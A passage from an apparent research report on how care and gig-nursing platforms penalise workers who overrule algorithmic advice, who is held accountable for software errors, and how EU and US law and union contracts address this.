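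Van Doorn argues that workers who need a platform's money have less freedom. This fits the model, because the same rule can produce a different k for different people. Losing a four-hour shift might mean a k of 4 for an aide with a full-time job elsewhere and 12 for one who pays her rent with her earnings from the app. The first aide would overrule the AI only when she was more than 75% sure she was right, and the second never would. A company could check this by comparing override rates between workers who depend on it for most of their income and workers who don't.

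Aides don't do this arithmetic, and they can be wrong about p. An aide who thinks she is right three times in four, but is right less than half the time, makes her clients worse off on average when she departs. An agency that worries about this has a reason to make departing harder. Asking for a written reason takes the aide a minute or two and gives a supervisor something to check. Taking away a shift hurts the aide far more and doesn't show whether she was right.

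It follows from Aghion and Tirole's point about initiative that a high threshold also discourages checking, because an aide who will do what the app says anyway has no reason to spend two minutes finding out whether it is right.

### What the companies sell

Companies largely set k, and what they charge for affects the value they choose. Gig nursing apps are free for nurses to join. Wells and Spilda report in their 2026 follow-up that the apps take a cut of workers' wages and charge facilities fees that range from tens of thousands to millions of dollars a year. One nursing home in Colorado reported paying Kare Technologies $2.9 million in 2022. Investors have put nearly $1.4 billion into the ten most prominent apps.

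Facilities pay for filled shifts and, increasingly, for software that sets the price of those shifts. CareRev's Smart Rates recommends hourly pay based on market demand and past performance. A hospital administrator who uses a different scheduling tool told researchers that without it the hospital would probably have raised pay for everyone who picked up a shift. Facilities are therefore partly buying a way to pay more for hard-to-fill shifts without paying more for the rest.

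An app with these customers has strong reasons to punish cancellations, since each one may cost it a fee and annoy the facility. It has little reason to care whether a nurse follows a clinical alert on the ward, because it earns the same either way. Gig nursing mostly fits this pattern. Wells and Spilda report that even declining a shift can lower a worker's standing. They also say that an open shift doesn't appear on several apps at once, so a nurse with a poor score on one app can't look for the same shift on another, which makes k larger.

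Penalties for cancelling shifts affect patients, because a nurse who judges that she is too tired to work a night shift safely has to weigh that against the harm to her platform score.

A hospital that runs its own app has different incentives. *Flexible Staffing Choices*, published by the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, gives the account of Betty Jo Rocchio, chief nurse of the Mercy hospitals. Mercy's software offers each open shift to permanent staff first, then to floating and gig nurses. AI sets the rate by demand, so a shift that someone has just dropped pays the most. Gig nurses need to work only one 12-hour shift a month. Rocchio reports that in two years Mercy cut its spending on premium labour by $52 million and filled 94% of its shifts, while agency nurses fell from 25% of its staff to 6%.

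The account comes from the executive who ran the project, and some of the fall in agency staff would probably have happened anyway as the pandemic eased. But it shows a buyer filling shifts largely by paying more for unpopular hours. Mercy deals with the consequences if a tired nurse makes a mistake, so the hospital has much more reason to let her refuse a shift than an outside app that charges by the shift does.

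*The 'Direct Care' Workforce*, a report by ICCR, a coalition of American investors, many of them religious, says that workforce management, often with constant surveillance, is a key selling point for several new apps for home care agencies. One offers agencies video cameras in clients' homes and advertises live updates that let them deploy staff according to need. An agency that has paid for this will want to act on what it sees, so an aide's unexplained departure from the plan is more likely to lead to a phone call than it was without monitoring.

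### What pulls the other way

Companies also lose money when workers leave. ICCR puts yearly turnover among American care workers as high as 60%, and an agency losing that many aides has good reason not to drive off more with petty penalties. But turnover has also become a reason to buy monitoring software. One app in ICCR's survey is marketed to agency owners as giving them "an upper hand on employee churn" through real-time information from staff.

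Platforms can also protect themselves from a worker shortage without treating individual workers better. Bayurgil, Pulignano and Kirchner (2026), in *Labour Governance of Platforms*, argue that food delivery and care platforms in Belgium govern labour by organising the wider market to maintain a steady, adaptable supply of workers. Where this works, an aide has little leverage in threatening to leave.

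Clients' loyalty to a particular aide probably protects her more. If a client asks for the same aide every week and would follow her to another agency, the agency risks losing both if it punishes her for staying 15 extra minutes. This protection is strongest in long relationships and almost absent in single shifts. Companies also know the value of these relationships, and ShiftMed's contract kept a nursing home from hiring a nursing assistant who wanted to stay there.

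Bad publicity can change a company's practice, as it seems to have done at Papa, which went back to human checks on its workers after reports of assaults. But newspapers that report assaults and deaths are unlikely to report that a client was washed at the wrong time because her aide was afraid to change the plan.

### Brookdale's staffing formula

Brookdale Senior Living, the largest American operator of homes for older people, gave its building managers software called Service Alignment to work out how many staff they needed. The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024) describes the software using court records, internal documents and interviews with more than 35 current and former employees. A company that Brookdale later acquired had timed caregivers with stopwatches as they made beds and changed soiled briefs. Service Alignment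 adds up the minutes that each resident's tasks should take and turns the total into a number of staff for each shift, so it isn't AI in any demanding sense.

Small errors add up in a calculation like this. Managers said that showering a resident with dementia can take two or three times as long as showering anyone else, because she may refuse to undress in front of someone she doesn't remember. If, say, 12 such residents each get 20 minutes but need 40, the shift is 240 minutes short, half of one worker's eight hours.

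Brookdale told McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, that the software was a guide and that local leaders had "autonomy and discretion" to adjust staffing. But former employees told the Post that managers who scheduled more staff than the software advised had to propose a plan of correction, and that those who repeatedly exceeded its recommendation risked losing part of their annual bonus. Brookdale called this description inaccurate but wouldn't elaborate.

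If the former employees are right, managers faced a much more certain and immediate penalty for overruling the software (k in the model) than for following it (F). Adding a caregiver put a manager over budget at once, and her superiors could see it. If she followed the software, months might pass before a resident fell, and then nobody could easily show that one more caregiver would have prevented it.

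Patricia McNeal, who ran a Brookdale home in Jacksonville, Florida, said she asked repeatedly for more help. When none came, she scheduled extra workers as "training" staff without approval, and Brookdale fired her for it. A few weeks later, a resident with dementia died after a fall, and state investigators cited the home for neglect. Brookdale denies wrongdoing in the death and calls McNeal's account inaccurate. The death doesn't prove that the staffing formula was at fault, but the firing is good evidence that a manager could lose her job for overruling it. Like the Norwegian aides, McNeal acted on her own judgement but kept it out of the record, in her case by labelling the extra workers as trainees.

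One manager did get the software's staffing number changed. The software hadn't accounted for the tiny elevators in a Chicago building, which meant more trips to take residents to dinner. Brookdale sent someone to time the trips and then restored the earlier staffing. The timings were the same kind of evidence the software used, but a caregiver who thinks a resident is lonely or frightened has no comparable evidence.

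Brookdale's executives, by contrast, could override the software when they chose. It recommended more staff at some homes, but a senior director, Kelly Rubin, emailed regional managers that no home would get more than two additional full-time employees, regardless of the recommendation. Rubin told the Post that she had meant to help local managers evaluate the new system's guidance. Even by her account, headquarters decided how much weight that guidance got. Managers did lose control over staffing, as the displacement view holds, but it went more to executives who could limit the software's effect than to the software or the people who had timed the work.

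The formula also affected what caregivers reported. Staff were supposed to tell their managers if a resident regularly needed more time than the software allowed, and the home could then raise her fees. At one Texas home, a resident who often wandered the hallways and needed redirecting paid an extra $703 a month. Many employees found it hard to keep raising prices for residents they worked with every day. If a caregiver says nothing to spare a resident the higher fee, the software keeps allowing too little time for her care.

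Much of this evidence comes from former managers, some of whom left on bad terms, and from lawsuits against Brookdale. In 2023 a federal judge refused to let some claims in a California case go ahead as a class action, partly because the residents hadn't shown that the homes were similarly staffed. That fits Brookdale's claim that managers had some discretion. In a Tennessee case, the residents' expert found that seven North Carolina homes each fell below the state's minimum for care staff on at least a tenth of shifts. Brookdale's expert replied that the count left out people such as cooks who helped with care when they had time.

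Legal liability should encourage a company to listen to its managers, but here it has had only a small effect. Brookdale settled a shareholder's suit over the staffing software in July 2025 without accepting the claims. *Brookdale to implement reforms, pay $1.9 million in attorney's fees* (Bonvissuto, 2025) reports that the company also agreed to governance reforms, which the court documents didn't specify. For scale, employing one fewer caregiver in each of the 652 homes that Brookdale then ran would save about $23 million a year, at the $34,900 median wage of American home care aides. Aegis Living, a smaller chain, paid $16.25 million in 2021 to settle two class actions that accused it of staffing to a budget instead of to residents' needs. Lawsuits of that size might change a company's financial calculations, but they take years.

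### When complying looks like caring

Companies can also make workers want to comply. Pulignano, Johnson and Marà studied care platforms in Belgium and France through 64 narrative interviews and found that the platforms justify AI-based management by tying it to accepted ideas about care. The platforms appeal to efficiency, civic contribution and the relationship between the worker and the person who pays for care, which they treat as a transaction. They present coordination by algorithm as useful to society, morally acceptable and necessary for the care to happen at all. The platforms adapt their wording to each country's institutions, but their reasoning is much the same in both.

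This matters to the model because D, the blame for departing and being wrong, includes the blame an aide puts on herself. An app might ask her to take an extra visit on a Sunday and add that the client will otherwise have no lunch. She may have a good reason to refuse, such as having worked nine days in a row and dropped a client's pills that morning. But the message makes refusing feel like abandoning someone, even though the agency left the visit without an aide. A company that can raise D this way needs a much smaller k.

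Platforms may be sincere when they talk this way. A scheduling system that finds someone to make lunch on a Sunday does help the client, and an aide who gladly accepts the visit hasn't lost any freedom. But when platforms use the same language for decisions made for other reasons, such as shortening a visit to suit the budget, an aide who objects seems to be objecting to care itself.

The interviews show how platforms justify themselves, not whether workers believe them. Some care workers resist, such as the gig workers Lien describes who called themselves "helpers" to make refusing easier.

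## Who is held responsible when the system is wrong

Blame for a mistake comes in several kinds, and the person who has to explain it often isn't the one who bears the consequences or the one who can correct it. The model of when an aide departs from her app simplifies this by representing the blame she expects as a single quantity.

### Four kinds of accountability

In a hypothetical case, a woman comes home from hospital on Monday and now needs two people to help her stand. Her home care agency fills Tuesday's visit through a staffing platform, whose app shows the aide a list of recommended tasks. The platform buys those recommendations from a software company. The company's program still uses the woman's old records, so it recommends that one person help her up. The aide, who has never met her, helps her up alone, and the woman falls and breaks her wrist.

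The agency has the contract with the family, so its coordinator has to call the woman's daughter and explain the fall. The coordinator can say that the aide followed the app, but not why the app gave that advice.

Someone may also face discipline. The agency gives the aide a low rating, and under the platform's rules she loses her access for two weeks.

The platform could be legally liable, meaning it would have to pay compensation. American employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so the daughter could sue the platform if it employs the aide, as ShiftMed employs its nurses.

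Finally, someone has to correct the error. Anyone can warn Wednesday's aide by phone, but only the software company can change how its program handles people who have just left hospital.

Small changes in the facts would move each kind of accountability to somebody else:

| Kind of accountability | Who has it here | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision | The agency's coordinator | The daughter arrives during the visit and asks the aide |
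| Facing discipline | The aide | The platform disregards ratings that result from its own advice |
| Legal liability | The platform | The aide is an independent contractor, so the daughter sues her or the agency |
| Putting the error right | The software company | The agency can correct the woman's record itself |

The aide's supervisor may not notice the software's error. Suppose the software gives bad advice on one visit in 200, and the agency's 40 aides make 1,000 visits a week. That is five bad recommendations a week, but the average aide will get one only about every eight weeks. A supervisor who reviews incidents one at a time will see five aides who each made one mistake. If 20 similar agencies use the software, the company that makes it could compare 100 cases a week, provided that the agencies' incident forms record what the software recommended.

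### Answering for a decision the software made

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. None worked in home care, but the interviews show that people can be expected to explain decisions they had little power to make.

The software flagged or suggested things to the six physicians, but they made the final decision and answered for it. The five bank employees had to explain loan decisions to customers, but software made those decisions. One employee said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the software had missed the point, but they had few ways to record the exception in it.

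The other five worked under systems that assigned tasks or recommended a course of action. A recruiting director said that choosing something other than the AI's recommendation felt like "the decision that needs defending". Lee and colleagues call the general pattern an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers still answer for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has moved to the system.

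A home care aide could be in all of these positions on the same day. She is like the physicians when she corrects a drafted note before signing it, and like the bank employees when she has to tell a client that the office has cut the client's Thursday visit. She can refuse when the app sends her to a stranger, but she will have to defend the refusal. The physicians' experience is probably the least useful guide to hers, because a doctor who disagrees with software has a licence and years of training to support her judgement.

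*The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop*, an analysis of what AI means in nursing assistants' work, reaches a similar view. Studies of AI in professional nursing concentrate on its potential to improve clinical judgement. For nursing assistants, the work consists of carrying out tasks, supplying data and correcting errors, without the authority to decide or any part in the design. A nursing assistant in a study described below remembered a system that required answers to 50 questions for each patient. If a recommendation based on those answers turns out badly, the software company can blame the answers she entered.

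### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the way blame settles on the nearest worker. Elish studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the human in a moral crumple zone takes the moral and legal blame when the whole system malfunctions. This can happen by accident or by intention, and it protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

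Elish was responding to the promise of a "human in the loop". According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, the phrase assures people that human judgement can always trump the machine, but shared control is more complicated in practice. That assurance can make an accident look like the fault of the human operator, who supposedly could have stepped in.

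Elish's idea applies when the system largely determined the outcome and the worker had little control over it but was blamed anyway. It doesn't excuse every worker who is blamed. An aide who sees that a client can't bear her own weight but follows the app's instruction to lift her alone has made a mistake of her own.

At least one incident in care comes close to a worker being blamed for an AI system's error. In *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026), an aide describes a care facility that had a "fancy toilet" with a heater and a water spray. She pressed the button without knowing how to work it, and the heat burned her client. The toilet involved no AI, and she did press the button. But she had not chosen the device, and in her account only she was blamed.

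*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which catalogues disputes over AI systems, reports that nearly half of the people in Arkansas's Medicaid home care programme suffered dramatic cuts in 2016. Clients and legal aid groups sued the state's Department of Human Services rather than the nurses who carried out the assessments, although the nurses were the workers closest to the people affected.

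The Arkansas nurses were probably protected from blame because the cuts hit too many people at once to be mistaken for one nurse's error, and because the state had openly taken the decision away from nurses. A nurse who kept the formal right to change the hours but had no time or encouragement to use it would have been easier to blame. This is a problem for the assistive principle, because keeping a person in charge on paper can leave her worse off than removing her from the decision.

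*Care ethics and the transformation of care* uses Elish's term for a somewhat different problem. It argues that when designers, clinicians, institutions and algorithms share responsibility, no one in particular takes up the person's need, and that the system can fail that person while working as designed. In the invented fall, the two problems would make each other worse. Once the platform has suspended the aide, the incident looks closed, and nobody asks why the program was using last week's records. Kawakami and colleagues, who list unwarranted blame among their AI failure loops, would expect the next version of the program to give the aide even less say.

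### Who gets sued

Lawsuits don't fit the crumple zone pattern well. The clients in Arkansas sued a state agency, the families who objected to nH Predict sued UnitedHealth, and the residents who objected to Service Alignment sued Brookdale. None of them sued a frontline worker. Lawyers usually pursue whoever can pay, and an aide earning $34,900 a year can't pay much. Even so, one nursing assistant in Green and colleagues' study believed that a caregiver, nursing assistant or nurse found negligent "could be sued".

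These suits provide little evidence about discipline, since a warning, a lost shift or a deactivation seldom reaches a court. The closest example is Brookdale's firing of a manager who had added staff without approval. The manager was punished for rejecting a formula, which would count as AI only under a loose definition. The suits also don't show whether any licensing board has punished a care worker for following or rejecting an AI output. Nursing boards' disciplinary records would be a good place to look, although most home care aides have no licence that a board could revoke.

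Writers on medical ethics have long disagreed about who should be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence for good health*, an older review of that literature, found that some writers held health professionals responsible for decisions made with AI, because these professionals already have a legal and professional duty to decide in their patients' interests. Others stressed the manufacturer's duty to make the product safe and effective. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on artificial intelligence in aging research and education* still treats responsibility for incorrect recommendations as a key open problem.

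The argument about professionals does not apply well to aides. A doctor has a duty to reach her own diagnosis, whatever the software suggests, but an aide's job description usually forbids her to diagnose, so she can hardly have a duty to correct a diagnosis.

An American case from outside care is testing whether the maker of a system can be held responsible. *Mobley v. Workday* is an ongoing class action by job applicants who say Workday's hiring software disadvantages people on grounds including race and age. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that employers had delegated traditional hiring functions to its tools. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, argued in a brief that an AI vendor can be liable as an employer's agent.

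A home care agency that lets a program assign its shifts has delegated something similar. An aide who suspected that the program gave older workers worse shifts might one day be able to use the same argument against its maker. The argument would not help the woman with the broken wrist, because the case concerns discrimination, not injury.

The National Council on Aging warns that errors in AI output can get agencies into trouble under privacy law, Medicaid and Medicare rules, labour law and contracts if nobody checks it. An agency can reduce that risk by paying someone to check, or it can require the aide to tick a box saying that she has checked. The second option costs the agency almost nothing and gives it a signature to cite afterwards.

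### What aides know about the software

A worker can't contest a program's decision unless she knows that a program made it. For *Who Is Running It?* (2025), Solano-Kamaiko, Tan, Ming and colleagues interviewed 22 home care workers, agency staff and worker advocates. The care workers did not understand how AI works, how others could use their data or why a system might keep it. They also did not know that AI already played a part in their jobs, mostly through the software agencies use to match them with shifts.

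The agency staff knew more, but not necessarily about how well the software worked. In a press account of the study, *AI is reshaping home care, but most workers don't know it* (2025), Solano-Kamaiko says that most of them assumed the systems were trustworthy "simply because they worked efficiently". A program could fill 95 of 100 open shifts by noon and still send the wrong aide to 20 of those clients, and a coordinator who looked only at the number of empty shifts wouldn't find out.

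A software supplier's description shows how little a coordinator may see. HHAeXchange's *Why We Built CareMatch* explains that the AI can find suitable caregivers and "can even confirm the shift", while the coordinator steps in when the situation isn't straightforward. This division of labour is sensible if someone can tell which situations are straightforward, but the visit to the woman just home from hospital would have looked routine to anyone working from her old records.

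The people Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues interviewed feared that workers would be held responsible for AI's mistakes and would have to prove the AI wrong. In the invented example of the fall, the aide would find this hard. She would need to show what the app recommended on Tuesday morning, but the platform has that log. She would also need to show that the woman's needs had changed on Monday, which the agency's or the hospital's records would confirm. The agency and the platform might both prefer the fall to be her fault. She could have taken a screenshot, but only if she had known there was something to dispute.

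Putting the whole burden on the employer would also have a drawback, because a careless aide could always say the app had told her to do it. A fairer rule would split the burden by who holds the evidence. The platform would produce the log, and the aide would describe what she saw in the room.

The interviews are evidence of what people in home care fear, not of how often employers have blamed a worker for an AI error. With 22 participants in three groups, they also can't show what share of aides is unaware of AI. Some aides may seem unaware because much matching software follows simple rules that they might reasonably not call AI. For someone contesting a match, though, knowing that a program made it matters more than knowing what kind of program it was. Solano-Kamaiko concludes that workers need to learn how AI applies in their own jobs rather than how it works in general. For example,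 knowing that her app updates its records once a week is more useful to an aide than a lesson on machine learning.

### Workshops on a house full of sensors

Green and colleagues asked care workers to think about a more ambitious system that doesn't yet exist. They held one workshop in September 2024 with six nursing assistants and another that November with 18 home aides, all Pacific Islanders who spoke Tongan and English. The participants saw mock-ups and a short video. In the video, sensors detect that Mr Jones is at greater risk of falling, a voice assistant tells him to sit down, and his aide gets an alert while she is doing the laundry. She then persuades him to do a balance exercise.

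The participants were therefore describing expectations of this system rather than experience with it, although they drew on things that had already happened to them. The method may also have drawn out their fears, because the researchers encouraged criticism and one warm-up exercise asked people to invent a change to an intelligent toilet that would get them fired. But one aide asked without prompting whether the system would take away her job.

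The workshops showed that the two groups differ in who would have to act on an alert. Nursing assistants in a facility report what they notice to nurses, who make the clinical decisions. An aide alone in a house has no nurse on site, and Green and colleagues warn that she could become responsible for an alert just because she is the person there. They suggest that the system should make clear what an aide should do herself and when she should pass the problem on.

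An alert can also create blame. Without sensors, an aide who is folding sheets while Mr Jones wobbles has done nothing wrong. But if a sensor sets off an alert, a log may show that it sounded at 10:14 and that she didn't come until 10:20. If the alarm was false, the six-minute delay still counts against her. If he fell, the log makes her look negligent, even if the previous three alerts were false alarms that sounded while she was helping him to the toilet.

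Some aides saw both a use and a danger in cameras. One said that families don't believe aides who report that a client was rude to them, and that a recording would settle it. But this aide and a colleague also warned that viewers could misread the footage or ignore the context. If a client with dementia slides from her chair and the aide grabs her arm, ten seconds of silent video could look like rough handling. Another aide thought that racist clients who pinch and hit would behave better on camera, but said that the system would also make caregivers "slaves to the camera".

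The aides disagreed about supervision. One wanted the system to remind workers who were neglecting their duties and only then alert the family, but two others called this micromanaging. Several said that they weren't allowed to use the bathroom in clients' homes but sometimes did, and worried that the intelligent toilet would reveal this. An accurate record would help an employer enforce that rule, which few people would defend.

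*Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* cites studies from before the pandemic in which care workers already feared that employers would use resident-monitoring technology to punish staff.

### When a record protects the worker

Recordings that expose a worker can also clear her of blame. An officer at one English council found that visit logs helped to settle complaints that a worker had not turned up, and a log of what the app recommended would be the best defence for the aide in the hypothetical fall. One aide in the workshops also saw a record of her hours as a way to ask for a raise, and designed a button that would log her activities alongside the camera footage.

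Ming, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Wage Theft and Technology in the Home Care Context*, found that well-designed tools could reduce errors in existing systems and make employers' processes easier to see, but also found drawbacks, including the burden of using the tools and the risk to privacy. A worker who must document her day to get the pay she is owed is doing extra work to correct someone else's mistake.

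Some protections for workers conflict with each other. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in Britain, recommends that smart home devices at least anonymise data linked to a particular worker, so that no one can use it later to discipline her. But anonymising the data would also destroy the evidence she would need if a family accused her of something six months after she left. Letting the worker keep a copy, and delete it when she chooses, would avoid this conflict only if the recording didn't also show the client, who has her own claim to privacy.

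Companies can also take some of the burden off workers by making a named person responsible for the software, as Hireup does for each of its AI systems. In the invented case, a named manager at the platform would have to find out why the program had used old records and press the software company to fix the problem. The daughter could take her questions to this manager, who would be better informed than the coordinator or the aide. But the aide would stay suspended unless the manager could also lift the suspension, and a court would still decide liability on other grounds.

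Without such a person, corrections depend on how hard each worker is willing to push. The homeless services workers who told Kuo and colleagues about wrong scores had to press for corrections one client at a time. They did not know how the software worked because the county had deliberately withheld that information.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *No Simple Fix*, argue that the harms AI does at work tend to follow existing inequalities between workers. A radiologist who notices that detection software misses a certain kind of bleed can disregard the software, and her colleagues will probably believe her. An aide who notices that an app keeps recommending one-person lifts for people just out of hospital may have nobody to tell except the coordinator who gave her the low rating. To show that it helps such an aide, Hireup or any company with a similar pledge could publish how many errors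 workers reported, how many it corrected, and how many penalties it cancelled because the worker had followed bad advice.

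## Whether law, contracts and design can keep AI assistive

A company can drop a pledge like Hireup's whenever it chooses. Laws, union contracts and the software's own settings can bind a company more firmly, but they differ in which of the five conditions for assistive AI they meet. Those conditions are that the worker knows AI is being used, has the time and information to judge it, can depart from its advice, is not penalised merely for doing so, and is held responsible only for what she controls.

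### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, has the most detailed rules. Each member state must write it into its own law. It applies to companies that organise paid work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. If a platform directs and controls a worker, the law must presume that the platform employs her unless it proves otherwise.

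The directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions about matters such as shifts, pay and suspension, so a company can't avoid it by saying that its AI only makes suggestions to a coordinator. It would cover a simple attendance rule like Clipboard's as well as a learned model.

The directive helps workers most by giving them information. By a worker's first working day, the platform must tell her which automated systems it uses, what main factors they consider and how much each factor matters. If an aide lost a long-standing client to a worker who lived nearer but had never met the client, she could work out from the platform's notice that the software gives travel time more weight than familiarity with the client.

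The care worker gets much less help with judging advice during a visit. The platform has to explain decisions about her, but it doesn't have to give her time to check an alert. It may not use its systems to put undue pressure on workers, though this rule protects only those who count as employees.

The directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the training and authority to override them, and bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining those staff for doing so. This would protect a coordinator who rejects a proposed match, but not an aide who rejects the app's advice about a client. The directive protects the aide from retaliation if she complains or enforces her rights, which is different from ignoring a recommendation.

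A worker can contest a penalty afterwards. Only a human may suspend her or close her account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. Clipboard locked out Kristin, the nursing assistant who collapsed in pain during a shift, for two weeks, so under these rules a reply could arrive on the last day of a suspension like hers. If the decision infringed the worker's rights and the platform can't undo it, the platform owes her compensation.

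Reviews of penalties can make an aide more willing to overrule her app. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared. In the threshold model, an aide who faced the heaviest penalty (k = 12) never overruled her app. If she expects a review to cancel half of such penalties, and counts the burden of appealing as 1, then k falls to 7. She will now overrule the app once she is 84% sure that she is right, so she will still sometimes follow advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

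The directive doesn't settle who pays when a client is hurt, but it lets courts order a platform to disclose evidence in cases about the directive's rules. If the aide in the invented fall challenged her suspension, she could use such an order to obtain the log of the app's instructions to her.

Workers may also take their ratings and reviews with them when they leave. Tish, the New York cleaner who lost the record of almost 700 jobs, would have kept it under that rule. Another rule bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations. This rule could matter in care, where a device that listens for a client's agitation also picks up the aide's voice.

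### Which care workers the directive reaches

The directive's definitions don't limit it to couriers and drivers, and *Clock ticking for national governments on platform directive* (2025), a statement from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), includes carers among the workers waiting for it. In care, the directive most clearly applies to on-demand platforms that assign jobs and set rates.

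Marketplaces are harder to classify. The directive's preamble excludes services that display providers and have no further involvement. A marketplace that ranks carers by families' reviews does more than display them, so a court could reasonably treat it as a platform. Even then, the directive's right to have a decision reviewed doesn't extend to "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation for people who sell services to consumers through an online intermediary. A self-employed carer who finds families through a marketplace may well be a business user, and would then have to rely on that regulation's complaints procedure.

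The status of an ordinary home care agency with scheduling software is also uncertain. The agency organises work and uses an automated system, but it counts as a platform only if it provides its service at least partly at a distance by electronic means.

Most of these workers can't yet use the new rights. Only four member states passed their laws by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, though Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already meet parts of the directive (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Spain, Belgium and France, where researchers have studied care platforms most closely, missed the deadline. Eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had published no draft by the day before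 the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that, on the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a whistleblower directive. Until a worker's own state acts, however, she generally can't rely on a directive in court against a private company.

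Older laws give some protection in the meantime. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A nursing assistant who went to work with COVID-19 to protect her attendance score faced a similar problem. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for removing drivers through automated systems.

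### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act sets design rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Under its 2024 text, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. An employer that uses one must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, and tell the affected workers about the system.

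High-risk systems include AI that recruits workers, evaluates their performance, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Software that matches aides with clients by personality would probably qualify, but software that assigns visits only by travel time probably wouldn't. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk.

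Employers had expected these rules to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament keeps up to date.

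The employment rules won't cover an alert that an aide's client may be about to fall, because the alert is about the client. If the product is a medical device, it may come under the Act's rules for AI in regulated products, which start in August 2028. So the EU will protect an aide fairly well when software makes decisions about her, but much less well when it advises her about a client.

### Staffing agency or bulletin board

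American lawmakers still disagree over whether a gig nursing app is a staffing agency. Several states require staffing agencies to register, check workers' credentials, and report what they pay nurses and charge facilities. Wells and Spilda found that since 2022 at least 17 states have drafted, proposed or passed measures that treat the apps as a separate kind of business, often called a "health care worker platform". Eight states had already passed more general laws that exempt platforms or make it easier for any company to use contractors. Three states are in both groups, so there are 22 in all.

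| State | What the law or bill does | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Exempts apps that use contractors from all staffing agency rules | In force |
| Utah | Registers apps but doesn't require reports on wages and charges | In force |
| Illinois | Exempts apps from a law that protects agency nurses from dismissal without just cause | Pending |
| Kansas | Defines the workers as contractors but makes apps provide workers' compensation | Pending |
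| Wisconsin | Exempts apps that use contractors from all state employment laws | Dead |
| New York | Applies the staffing agency rules to apps | In force |

The platforms' case has some force, although Wells and Spilda report it mainly to rebut it. A staffing agency usually interviews a nurse and places her in one facility for several weeks, while an app lets her pick single shifts herself. Van Wanggaard, a Wisconsin state senator, compared the apps to "an online bulletin board". Rick Gundrum, a state representative who co-sponsored the same bill, argued that most of the nurses have other full-time jobs and want to be contractors. Gundrum cited no studies, but most of the workers Wells and Spilda interviewed planned to stay on the apps, which partly supports his argument. Rules written for placements of several weeks could also make a single evening shift too expensive to fill.

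But a bulletin board doesn't score the people who read it or decide who sees a notice first. In April 2026 Clipboard was offering "Quick Bid" shifts, in which nurses have five minutes to name a rate, the lowest bid wins, and the winner can't cancel. A nurse who wins a shift and then wakes with a fever has no approved way to stay home, even if she judges that she should keep away from patients.

At a meeting of a Wisconsin advisory council in February 2026, Gundrum told a union representative that the platforms follow the same model as staffing agencies. He didn't know how they make sure that nurses understand a hospital's own safety procedures. A spokesman for more than 500 Wisconsin long-term care facilities, which are potential customers of the apps, testified that it was hard to ensure that app workers had the right training, and that poor service from them had led to serious trouble with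 regulators. The bill died when the session ended.

New York took the opposite approach in 2025, requiring apps to register each year and report every quarter on how many workers they engage and what they pay them. Clipboard, Nursa and Kare, which had all lobbied in the state, do not operate there now. The timing suggests that the rules put them off, but doesn't prove it. Nurses who preferred those apps can no longer use them there. The reports will cover pay, but not how an app calculates a nurse's score or how many nurses it has removed.

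These measures affect what a nurse risks by overruling software, though none determines whether she may do so. A contractor usually has no sick pay, and under the Illinois bill an app could drop a nurse without the just cause that an agency would need. The STORM Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would let the president deploy contractor nurses through the apps in an emergency. It would also protect the platforms from liability if a patient is injured, making the nurse easier to blame than the company that sent her.

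### Union contracts and state laws on clinical judgement

A union contract can directly protect workers who reject an AI tool's advice, which the EU's rules don't do. If a contract bars a hospital from disciplining a nurse who rejects a recommendation in good faith, and the hospital disciplines her anyway, her union can take the case to an arbitrator. The hospital then has to justify its decision. A promise to consult the union before buying AI would also be useful, but it wouldn't reduce the penalty a nurse expects for disagreeing with a tool.

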